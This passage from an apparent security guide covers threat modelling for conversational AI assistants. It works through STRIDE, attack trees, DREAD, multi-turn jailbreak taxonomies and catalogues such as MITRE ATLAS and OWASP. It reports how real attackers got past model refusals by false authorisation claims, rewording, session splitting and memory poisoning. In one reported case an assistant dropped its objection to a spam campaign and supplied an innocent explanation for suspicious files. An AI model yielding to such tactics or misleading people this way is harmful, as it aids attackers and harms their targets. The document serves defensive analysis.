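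*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe tool use to the six categories. The extra categories help analysts remember to look for these threats, but an analyst who applies them one component at a time can still miss the questions about flat 4.

Field evidence suggests that the choice of threat-modelling method matters. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three methods on one company's system, which uses language models to process customers' e-mails and write market reports. All three methods found data poisoning, leaks of sensitive information and resource exhaustion. The one built on STRIDE missed prompt injection, which the other two caught. None identified excessive agency, meaning that the system can do more than its task requires. The study covered only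 one system, and the researchers had to match each method's findings to OWASP's categories themselves, but missing excessive agency is a serious gap for anyone mapping an agent.

### Attack trees and DREAD

To build an attack tree, the analyst starts with the attacker's goal and writes beneath it the steps that could achieve it. The analyst joins the steps with AND if the attacker needs all of them, or with OR if any one is enough. To enter flat 4 unseen, the burglar must learn when it is empty AND where the key is. For either fact, the burglar could ask the assistant OR watch the building.

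Attack trees suit multi-turn attacks better than STRIDE does, because an AND node can show how several harmless answers combine into one harmful result. But a plain AND node doesn't record the order of the steps, or whether an early answer makes a later one more likely. The analyst can partly make up for this by noting the order, which steps must share a session and how many tries the attacker gets. The steps at the bottom of the tree may also be ordinary questions, which the agency can't simply ban.

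Analysts use DREAD to score threats they have already found. They rate each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 1 to 10, and average the ratings. If they score each message separately, the question about the key gets almost the lowest rating for damage. Scoring the whole sequence fixes this, but the reproducibility rating then depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

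The average can also hide how severe a risk is. Suppose the burglary scores 10, 3, 6, 1 and 5, and a rude reply scores 1, 8, 8, 3 and 5. Both average 5, although no agency would regard them as equally urgent. Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood for a related reason, which is that at a billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times daily. It recommends using impact to decide which risks come first and likelihood to decide how to respond, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. This rule is safer for conversations because estimates of likelihood are especially unreliable there.

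### A healthcare assistant

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to an assistant that answers patients' and doctors' questions using health records. It adapts the design of openCHA, an open-source health agent, and assumes that the operator runs a ready-made model on its own servers.

They first limited the scope, leaving poisoned training data to contracts with the model's supplier and excluding the risk of people relying on wrong answers. Their diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. They then looked for threats to each element using STRIDE and a catalogue that combined MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, with entries from OWASP's list and conventional cyberattacks. They sorted the threats into conventional attacks on infrastructure,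 adversarial attacks on the machine-learning model, and conversational attacks, which work through user input or outside text that reaches the model.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's results depended on how they drew the model in their diagram. They drew it as a process, so all six STRIDE threats applied to it. If they had drawn it as a data store, spoofing and elevation of privilege would not have applied. If they had reached the model through a supplier's interface, they would have drawn it as an external entity and considered mainly spoofing and repudiation. Many operators do reach the model this way, and they need to look for prompt injection on the arrows into the model instead.

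Prompt injection appeared in two places, in the data flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. An input filter could address the first, and further training of the model could address the second. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that different teams usually own these defences and often work separately.

The map covers accumulated conversation less well. One trust boundary encloses the components that plan and carry out tasks and the store that holds user prompts and intermediate data. Everything inside it is treated as trusted by everything else, so a patient's earlier words can return to the model from a trusted store. The published threats to that store include altered records and injected metadata, but not ordinary messages that build up over a session.

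In a follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), the same researchers concluded that threats listed component by component were too abstract to rank. They drew attack trees for three goals and published the details of one, interfering in medical procedures, which does include memory poisoning. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, basing likelihood mainly on the easiest route to each harm.

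| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's context reaching another's session | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgements, not yet checked with clinicians or security staff. The low score for mixing up patients reflects only the harm to treatment, since leaked records come under another of the three goals. A clinic that read only this table would underrate the failure. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to such systems, one risk became more severe in a scenario where the attacker needed no special privileges, which is another reason not to copy scores between systems.

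### What each party could do to the others

*LLM Platform Security*, by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, starts from the parties instead of the components. It studies ChatGPT's plugin store, which let outside developers connect their services to the chatbot. OpenAI has since closed the store, but the method suits any platform where several outsiders share a conversation.

They first listed what plugins, users and the platform could each do, and assumed that none of them trusted the others. They collected known attacks from web, mobile and smart-device platforms, kept those that were possible with these abilities, and used attack trees to look for new ones. They grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal and by who could attack whom. In June and July 2023, they checked the list against 268 plugins and a few later ones. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, and tried out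 the suspicious ones. They revised the list whenever they discovered a new attack or found that a listed one was infeasible.

| What a plugin could do | Plugins showing the potential |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Hijack a user's account elsewhere | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the chatbot's session | 6 |

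These counts measure opportunities for attack, and some of the behaviour probably came from careless design. Two cases show why sharing a conversation mattered. A plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions included an instruction to always reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered only in English for the rest of the session, even if the user never used the plugin. Another plugin turned conversations into PDF files. When the researchers used it after typing a server password into the same chat, the plugin also received the password.

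Neither problem would stand out in a review of one plugin or one message. Iqbal and colleagues found them by asking what each party could do with text meant for another. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed, and their case is stronger when it comes to users, whose data and accounts were exposed.

### Mistakes that surface later

If the map leaves out memory, an investigator can miss how an attack began, because the evidence may be spread across separate conversations. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, a message triggers those instructions and the assistant changes its memory. The attacker then receives updates to the user's schedule. An investigator who reads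 only the later conversation will not find the document. To connect the memory change to the document, the operator has to log each change to memory along with the source of the text.

Treating tool output as trusted leads to actions that no user requested. Chu attributes every tool-related attack in the survey to this error, which lets the system's least trustworthy source give it instructions. The user's messages look innocent in the log, so an investigator may conclude that the model made a random mistake and leave the channel open to attack.

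Some teams copy the intended authority into the column for actual authority. The design then passes review, and the mismatch appears only when a tester or an attacker plants an instruction. Other teams never update the map, so when a new tool or a longer-lived memory adds a channel, nobody assesses it. The first sign of the problem may be a passage in the context that nobody can trace.

Teams also forget harms to people. In the field test by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, seven of the company's developers gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding threats that involve human behaviour. These harms rarely trigger a security alert, so the letting agency would more likely hear of one through a complaint, perhaps from a tenant who smelled gas and spent ten minutes answering questions about the boiler.

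## Describing the attacker: goal, access, knowledge and budget

A map shows where text can enter a system, but the risk from each channel depends on who uses it. At the letting agency, a curious tenant and a patient burglar type into the same message box. "Someone might misuse the assistant" fits both and is too vague to test. The analyst needs to write down what the attacker wants, what they can see and send, what they know, and how long they will keep trying.

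### The attack loop

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiments on the order of messages, describe all multi-turn jailbreaks as one loop involving an attacker, a target model and a judge. At each turn, the attacker reads the conversation so far and chooses the next message, the model replies, and the judge scores how close the attacker has come to the goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold before the turns run out.

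For a single conversation, a slightly condensed version of the loop looks like this:

| Step at turn *t* | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The attacker A, pursuing the goal *T*, writes a message | *q*ₜ ~ A(*T*, *H*ₜ₋₁) |
| The target model V replies | *r*ₜ ~ V(*q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁) |
| The exchange joins the history | *H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)} |
| The judge J scores what the attacker has obtained | *s*ₜ = J(*O*ₜ, *T*) |

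The attack succeeds if *s*ₜ ≥ τ at some turn *t* ≤ *N*, where τ is the threshold and *N* is the turn limit. The sign ~ means that the same input can lead to different messages or replies. *H*₀ is whatever is in the context before the first message, such as the system prompt. *O*ₜ is the material given to the judge, which may be the latest reply or something assembled from many replies.

An attacker can also run *K* conversations in parallel, each with its own history, and carry information between them. If *K* stays the same throughout, the attacker can send at most *N* × *K* messages.

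### A secret word in five turns

To see how the loop works, suppose the quiz host's system prompt contains the secret word LEMON. The player's goal, *T*, is to learn the first letter. The judge's score is the number of letters the player has ruled out. The threshold τ is 25, because ruling out 25 letters leaves only one.

As before, the player keeps halving the alphabet, choosing each question after reading the last answer.

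| Turn | Player asks whether the letter comes before | Letters still possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | A to M | 13 |
| 2 | G | G to M | 19 |
| 3 | J | J to M | 22 |
| 4 | L | L and M | 24 |
| 5 | M | L | 25 |

The player succeeds at the fifth turn, so the same questions would have failed under a four-turn limit. A judge who considered a fifty-fifty guess good enough, and so set the threshold at 24, would have recorded success at turn four. A judge who looked only at the latest reply would never have recorded success, because the host's last reply is just "yes". A report that the host "resisted" the player therefore has to state the turn limit, the threshold and what the judge was shown.

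The player could ask all 25 questions needed for the whole word in one session (*N* = 25, *K* = 1) or split them across five sessions, with five questions about a single letter in each (*N* = 5, *K* = 5).

### Where the evidence on real attackers comes from

The loop leaves many choices open, and an analyst who guesses at them may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Two kinds of record from 2026 help analysts make these choices.

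In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of records left by people using AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These programs often leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. The researchers also recovered memory files, standing instructions and finished tools. They call the collection "a significant corpus" without giving its size, and its cases vary widely. One consists of 64 sessions, and another of two very long sessions in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. A third contains no conversation, only the instruction files and what the assistant built.

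Most of the people in these logs got the models to help them, and Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many simply claimed to own the target system, or to be taking part in a security contest or bug bounty programme. Others split the work across several sessions and files. Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection.

The sample limits how far this conclusion generalizes. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the researchers found the records because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake. The sample therefore probably over-represents careless attackers, who may also be the least likely to use elaborate techniques. Attackers who gave up after a refusal would also have left less to find. The study gives no count of refused and granted requests, so "common" is the researchers' reading of the logs and can't be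 converted into a rate.

AI laboratories see a different sample, the accounts they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. They are a small selection, since Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million accounts banned for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025. Neither sample includes attackers who made no mistakes and triggered no alerts.

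Anthropic's evidence on dividing up work is consistent with the logs. An Iranian group building surveillance malware broke its projects into requests that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the group spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no figure for those sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The high refusal rate for openly malicious requests still qualifies the bleak conclusion from the logs.

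Some attackers do use elaborate techniques. Anthropic also describes AI companies that tried to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its hidden reasoning, and some of them developed complicated methods to get it.

### Position, access and knowledge

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker talks to the model directly, but the job candidate who hides instructions in a CV sends one piece of text, never sees a reply and learns only whether an interview follows. The loop needs changing to fit that case. The operator can also be the attacker. Anthropic found an app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's system prompt looked like an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed how the studio was making money from the deception. A model provider has to plan for a malicious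 operator, but the letting agency can leave one out of its threat model because it writes its own system prompt.

An attacker with black-box access sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, while one with white-box access can also use internal signals, such as the model's representations of a request. An operator that builds on an open-weight model should assume that attackers can study a copy of it in private. For a hosted model, the usual assumption is black-box access, but the attacker may or may not know the system prompt. The loop, taken literally, gives the attacker the same history as the target model, including any system prompt. In the quiz, the player could then read LEMON in the instructions.

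The knowledge that matters to an attacker is often non-technical. One man in the Cisco Talos logs was building a system to send bulk e-mail to tens of millions of addresses. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he answered that they were former users of his own website, the assistant withdrew its objection and even supplied an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies. He needed only a claim that the model could not check. An analyst should therefore list the claims an attacker could make and note which ones the system can verify. At the letting agency, for example, the list would include the claim to be looking after a neighbour's flat, which anyone can make.

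The evidence on technical skill looks contradictory. Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices in the logs built tools that worked poorly, and they couldn't improve them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation).

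The first study measured the quality of what people built, while the second used a risk score that combined signs of intent, the help the model could give and the likely harm, with Claude grading each user's skill. Guru and colleagues also studied only banned accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which may have narrowed the range of skill and weakened the correlation. Both findings are compatible with a novice who builds clumsy tools but still does damage.

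Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's interface was no better a guide to risk. Four in five of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, and people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only the coding tool had much the same risk scores. The highest-scoring attacker used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk attackers, but had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. "Skilled" and "unskilled" are therefore poor labels for a threat model. A more useful record covers what the attacker knows about the subject and what software they use with the model.

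### Fixed plans and adaptation

An attacker with a fixed plan writes all the messages in advance. An adaptive attacker chooses each one after reading the last reply, as the quiz player did. Li and colleagues note that fixed plans take few resources and are easy to reproduce but can't recover when the model resists. Adapting takes more messages and gives less predictable results.

In the quiz, a fixed plan can work as well as an adaptive one if the host answers every question. The player could number the letters from 1 to 26, write each number with five binary digits and prepare one question for each digit, such as whether the letter is in a certain list. The five answers identify the letter, whatever order they come in. If the host declines one question, up to two letters remain possible and the player has no prepared questions left. An adaptive player would reword the question or ask a different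 one.

A test that replays a fixed script is useful for checking whether an update has made a system worse, but it tends to understate what a persistent person could do. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to prepare a weekly report on people whom Chinese security officials regarded as troublemakers. The user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another case, a firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same work.

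An attacker needs feedback to adapt, so the analyst should ask whether the attacker can tell when a message has worked. The quiz player can check a guess at once, but a burglar who gets a false answer about flat 4 may not find out until they reach the flat.

### People and programs

A person working by hand can notice that a reply sounds hesitant and change approach, but may tire after a dozen attempts. A program can try thousands of variations overnight if it has some way to score them. Even a very low success rate is then little reassurance, because the attacker can reuse the attempts that work. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed. The attacker then used the few that had worked in a larger campaign.

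Many real operations combine human and automated work. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit that ran unsupervised to break into computer networks. Its operators gave narrow roles to more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. In the cases from Anthropic, people mostly chose the targets and reviewed the results themselves. The letting agency might face a burglar who uses a chatbot to draft fluent, plausible questions and then types them in by hand. A defence that looks only for machine-like speed would miss this attacker, because the questions would arrive at a human pace.

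### Sessions and accounts

An attacker can work in one session, in related branches or in separate sessions. With branches, the attacker pursues the same goal in several conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others. The quiz player might open three chats, ask for the first letter in a different way in each, and continue with whichever host is most forthcoming. With separate sessions, the attacker pursues a different part of the goal in each and combines the answers outside the system, as in the five-session version of the quiz. How much a monitor would have to see to recognise the attack depends on which of these the attacker uses.

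Both kinds of record include people who used separate sessions. Axios mentions users who started a new session partway through a task to get round restrictions. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that wrote guidance software for rockets and divided the work so that no single session revealed its full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, a report by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East on OpenAI's cases from 2025, describes Russian-speaking operators who sought help step by step after ChatGPT had blocked their direct requests.

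If a system has memory, an attacker can use one session to influence later ones. One fraudster in the Cisco Talos logs wrote into the assistant's stored memory that every target had already been approved. Each later session began with that claim in its context, so he never had to argue the point again. For such a system, the analyst should include whatever persists from one session in *H*₀ for the next.

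Accounts do not map one-to-one to attackers, although analysts often assume they do. According to Anthropic, a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI (2025) describes a malware developer who managed several ChatGPT accounts. Conversely, an account used to draft a virus-research grant turned out to belong to a reseller and was shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys, which mixed the attack with the owners' legitimate traffic.

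The operator largely determines how many accounts an attacker can have. Anyone with an e-mail address can open another free chatbot account. The letting agency gives access only to tenants, so a burglar who wanted a second account would have to steal one or persuade another tenant to help.

### The user who means no harm

Some harmful conversations have no attacker, as Lu and colleagues' work on drift showed. The attack loop starts from a harmful goal, so it can't represent the user in such a conversation.

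The analyst can adapt it by replacing the attacker's goal with a list of outcomes the operator wants to avoid. For the letting agency, one would be that a tenant who smells gas isn't promptly told to leave. The judge then looks for that outcome anywhere in the conversation. *N* becomes the length of a long but ordinary session. Nobody is searching for a weakness, so the number of failures to expect depends on traffic. If one conversation in a thousand goes wrong and the agency has 2,000 a month, it should expect about two failures a month.

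Legitimate users can look like attackers. Cisco Talos often couldn't tell whether someone testing a website was working for a client or had made that up to persuade the model. One workspace did appear legitimate, because its instructions listed which systems the researcher was authorised to test and which were off limits. Anthropic banned the accounts of scientists who used Claude for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, but its report does not assert that they intended harm.

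Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. An operator has the same difficulty whenever an honest user has reason to send the same messages as an attacker. A good description of an attacker therefore includes that honest user and any evidence that would distinguish the two. For example, a tenant who asks when the plumber is coming usually has a repair booked, and the agency can check that.

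### A form to fill in

The completed form below describes the burglar at the letting agency. The numbers are assumptions that the agency should be able to justify.

| Entry | What to write | The burglar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the attacker wants | Learn when flat 4 is empty and where the key is |
| Success | What the judge counts, and which replies the judge may combine | Someone reading all the burglar's sessions could state both facts |
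| Position | User, operator or outsider whose text reaches the model | User, on a borrowed or stolen phone |
| Access | What the attacker can see | Replies only |
| Knowledge | Useful facts, and claims the system can't check | The neighbour's name; can claim to be looking after the flat |
| Method | Fixed or adaptive; by hand or automated | Adaptive, by hand |
| Sessions | Turns in each, number of sessions, and what carries over | Ten turns in each of five sessions over two weeks; the assistant's notes carry over |
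| Accounts | How many, and what another would cost | One; another would mean stealing a second phone |
| After a refusal | What the attacker does next | Rewords the question, returns another day, then gives up and watches the building |
| Honest counterpart | Who would send similar messages, and how to tell | A tenant with a repair booked |

An agency would fill in a separate form for each attacker it takes seriously. A tenant trying to talk the assistant into compensation would have a different goal, would know the tenancy well and might keep trying for months.

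Analysts most often go wrong in the entry about refusals, where some assume that the attacker stops after the first one. A tester makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing, by recording a pass after the assistant refuses a single request for the neighbour's schedule. The attackers on record reworded their requests, split them up or moved elsewhere. After Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude, the platform's operator was back within days, and the platform came to route sensitive requests to models with looser safeguards. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports. In the same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that such operators may use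 different models at different stages of their work.

A refusal can also come too late. One novice in the Cisco Talos logs was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the assistant began to object only after delivering the basic version. In the loop, an attack succeeds once the score reaches the threshold, even if the model refuses afterwards.

How much another model helps the attacker depends on what the operator is protecting. The attacker may be able to get general knowledge, such as how to defeat a boiler's safety cut-off, from a chatbot with weaker safeguards. No other chatbot has access to the time of the plumber's visit to flat 4, so the agency's own refusals matter more for protecting that information.

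The opposite mistake is to give the attacker unlimited tries. Given enough independent attempts, a defence that fails once in a hundred tries and one that fails once in a hundred thousand will both fail, so the analyst has no reason to prefer the better one. Some attackers do have very large budgets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began by early July 2026, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 accounts were involved. Those attackers wanted material for training a competing model. A burglar won't put anything like that effort into getting information from a letting agency's chatbot that they could get by watching the building for an afternoon.

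Safeguards can also limit what an attacker gets, even if the attacker keeps trying. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judges that those models gave limited help. Those filters would have appeared worthless in a threat model that assumed an attacker with unlimited resources.

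The agency may not know whether its burglar would open five sessions or fifty. It can test both, and if the assistant resists the attack over five sessions but not over fifty, a limit on sessions is probably worth having.

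## Choosing a taxonomy of conversational attacks

The burglar's form describes one attacker, but the letting agency may have overlooked other ways to attack its assistant. The agency also needs shared names for attacks, so that its developers, testers and incident investigators mean the same thing. A taxonomy, which is a set of named classes with rules for assigning attacks to them, can help with both. A taxonomy for finding threats should leave no gaps, even if its classes overlap, while one for labelling records needs definitions precise enough that two people reading the same transcript choose the same label.

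Published taxonomies differ mainly in the attribute they use to sort attacks. If the teenager uses a series of pirate scenes to get the storytelling app to swear, an analyst could classify the attack by how the teenager spread the aim across the messages, by the tactic (a story), by the weakness it exploits in the app or by the skill it requires.

### Sorting by how the attacker organises the aim

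Li and colleagues sort multi-turn jailbreaks into four classes, according to which part of their attack loop the attacker uses to organise the harmful aim.

In **dialogue escalation**, the attacker uses earlier messages to make a later request seem ordinary, as in the pirate story. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds: building up agreement in small steps, shaping the context in which the model reads a later request, and dividing a goal into questions that each look harmless. The quiz player who halves the alphabet is using the third kind. "Escalation" describes this kind poorly, because the player's fifth question is no bolder than the first.

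In **strategy refinement**, the attacker keeps the goal fixed and plans or revises how to reach it. Suppose the quiz player asks for a rhyme and the host declines. The player concludes that the host is guarding the word's sound but perhaps not its meaning, and asks what the thing is used for. The class covers automated searches guided by a score, attacker models that read each reply and reason about what to change, and plans written in advance, even though nobody refines those plans during the attack.

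In **trajectory branching**, the attacker makes several linked attempts at the same goal. The quiz player did this by comparing the answers from three chats, which would not count as branching without that comparison. Branches can also share a beginning, as when an attacker returns to an earlier point in a chat and tries another path.

In **session splitting**, the attacker divides the goal across isolated sessions so that none contains all of it, as in the five-session version of the quiz. Branching, by contrast, repeats the whole goal in every conversation.

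| Class | What the attacker organises | Example | Published methods with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of the messages | Pirate scenes that grow angrier | 40 of 45 |
| Strategy refinement | The route to the goal | Switching from rhymes to meanings after a refusal | 32 of 45 |
| Trajectory branching | Several linked attempts at one goal | Three chats, continuing with the most forthcoming host | 8 of 45 |
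| Session splitting | The division of the goal | One letter per session | 3 of 45 |

The last column adds up to more than 45 because a method can have several labels. Li and colleagues record the use of images, tools, memory and human attackers separately, so presenting part of an attack as an image doesn't change its class.

They also compared the strength of the three kinds of strategy refinement. They built all three from the same attack program, allowed each seven turns and the same number of retries, and tried them on 100 harmful goals. On GPT-4o, the fixed plan achieved 54% of the goals, the automated search 64% and the reasoning attacker 82%. The order was the same on the other three models. Each step up also gave the attacker more resources, such as a pool of plans instead of one, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, success rates on GPT-4o varied by 28 percentage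 points among attackers with the same seven-turn limit, so the number of turns alone doesn't fully describe an attack.

### How the four classes were derived

Li and colleagues searched preprint servers, publishers' libraries and conference sites, and followed citations in both directions. They finished on 10 August 2026 with 60 distinct records. They rejected four, set aside 11 surveys, benchmarks and similar works for comparison, and kept 45 attack methods.

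A method qualified only if it involved at least two messages from the attacker with the model's replies, or several coordinated conversations. This rule excludes single prompts that contain an invented dialogue, and attacks that the attacker prepares in advance and sends as one request. It would therefore exclude the folded conversations that Ha and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also left out studies of prompt injection and memory unless those studies reported a jailbreak. The classes may suit those attacks too, but they were not built to describe attackers like the job candidate who hides instructions in a CV.

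A second reviewer checked the labels, and the two independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods. They settled the other five by going back to the original papers. Some agreement was likely by chance, because 23 methods ended up with the same pair of labels, dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. But if both reviewers had assigned labels at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed on only about 15.

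Most of the disagreements were about whether an attacker revised the strategy during the attack or beforehand, and whether several branches were coordinated. The reviewers could look for answers in papers that explain how each attack works, but an investigator with only a log would find both questions harder to answer.

A single label gives limited information about a method because the classes overlap. Of the 45 methods, 33 have more than one label, and 40 have the label "dialogue escalation". From that label alone, a reader can therefore learn little more than that the method is a multi-turn jailbreak. The labels for branching and splitting are more informative because they are rarer.

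Branching and splitting also have the least evidence behind them. Li and colleagues found no implementations of either that were suitable for controlled tests, so they analysed both without experiments. There are only three published methods for splitting, but real attackers do split their work, as the group in Yemen did with its rocket software. An operator therefore shouldn't use the number of papers on a class to estimate how often it will meet that class.

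### Sorting by tactic

Other taxonomies sort attacks by what the messages look like. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, an early example from 2024, lists tactics used by human attackers, including disguising the wording, placing the request in a fictional or urgent scenario, and asking a series of innocuous questions that together draw out harmful information. The list mixes tactics that can fit in one message, such as disguised wording, with tactics that need several, such as a series of questions. Li and colleagues give the same collection of attacks three of their four labels. One of the three is trajectory branching, which the list of tactics does not show.

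*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dialogues in Chinese and English, takes a similar approach. It uses seven attack methods, including role play and topic change. A tester can write dialogues for each tactic on such a list and check that none is missing. But the label "topic change" does not record whether the attacker later returned to the first topic, which may be the step that mattered.

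Cisco's researchers use separate sets of labels for conversations and single prompts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models under five strategy families, including Crescendo (gradual escalation), role-play and the reframing of a refused request. It omits a sixth family because there were too few tests of it per model.

The codes for single prompts came from Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, a hierarchy that runs from the attacker's objective through techniques to subtechniques. For example, obfuscation in a direct prompt injection and context manipulation in a jailbreak have separate codes.

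The mismatch between the two sets of labels weakens the report's main comparison. Conley and Chang found that models rank differently under single-turn and multi-turn attack, but a reader can't find out why by following one mechanism from the single prompts into the conversations. The strategy families are still useful for describing a given model's weaknesses, because success rates varied far more between models within a family than between families.

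### What the security catalogues say about conversations

Security teams already use several catalogues of threats to AI systems. All of them cover far more than conversation, and multi-turn attacks are a small part of each.

**MITRE ATLAS.** MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, sorts attacks first by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and then by technique, meaning how. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation. Three techniques matter most for conversations:

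- **LLM Jailbreak (T0054)** covers attempts to get past a model's safety behaviour. Its description lists nine common strategies, one of which is "Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo". The strategy has no code of its own.
- **LLM Prompt Injection (T0051)** has three subtypes. Besides indirect injection, these are direct injection, which comes from the user, and triggered injection, which waits for an action by the user or an event in the system.
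- **AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080)** covers instructions planted in an agent's memory or in a chat thread, where they continue to affect its behaviour.

The definition of thread poisoning requires malicious instructions, so it doesn't cover every multi-turn attack. In MITRE's example, one malicious message in a shared Slack channel changes how an agent later responds to other people. The pirate conversation doesn't fit this definition because each request is acceptable on its own and the harm comes from the series.

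ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique on three levels, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. These grades help an analyst separate laboratory results from real attacks, but they apply to whole techniques. The "realized" grade for LLM Jailbreak therefore does not establish that multi-turn jailbreaks have appeared in a real incident.

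A grade can also become outdated. Memory poisoning still had the grade "demonstrated" in the July data, but in August Cisco Talos described the fraudster who wrote into an assistant's memory that all his targets had been approved.

**The OWASP lists.** OWASP publishes one list of ten risks for language-model applications and another for agents. OWASP (2026) released the current language-model list in August. The ten risks, in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are:

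1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The list has no separate entry for any multi-turn attack. It also mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with weaknesses, such as excessive agency, and outcomes, such as misinformation. One incident can therefore correctly fit several entries. If the letting assistant releases a key after reading a planted instruction, the letting agency could record both prompt injection and excessive agency.

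The 2026 text does address persistence. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti, an injection saved in memory affects every later interaction that reads from that memory. This covers a hidden instruction that survives the session, but not a harmful goal that a user pursues through ordinary questions.

OWASP's list for agents, released in December 2025, comes closer to covering conversational attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the list's entry on memory and context poisoning as including the context window and effects that carry across sessions or agents. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list also has entries for insecure communication between agents and for exploiting people's trust in an agent.

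An attack can match a risk on OWASP's agent list without taking several turns. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines one of those risks, goal hijacking, as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions, and a single document can do that in one turn. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes goal hijacking and rogue agents, another risk on the list, as having "no single-turn equivalent", which is too strong for goal hijacking.

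NIST's 2025 taxonomy relies heavily on who the attacker is and what they want. That helps in deciding whom to defend against, but it can put a jailbreak in one message and a jailbreak spread over ten in the same class.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty attacks that could affect language models in schools and universities. It draws the list from about 70 works, including papers published between 2020 and 2024, and sorts the attacks by whether they target the model or its infrastructure and by how sophisticated the attacker has to be. Using DREAD, it rates "multi-step jailbreak" as one of four critical attacks.

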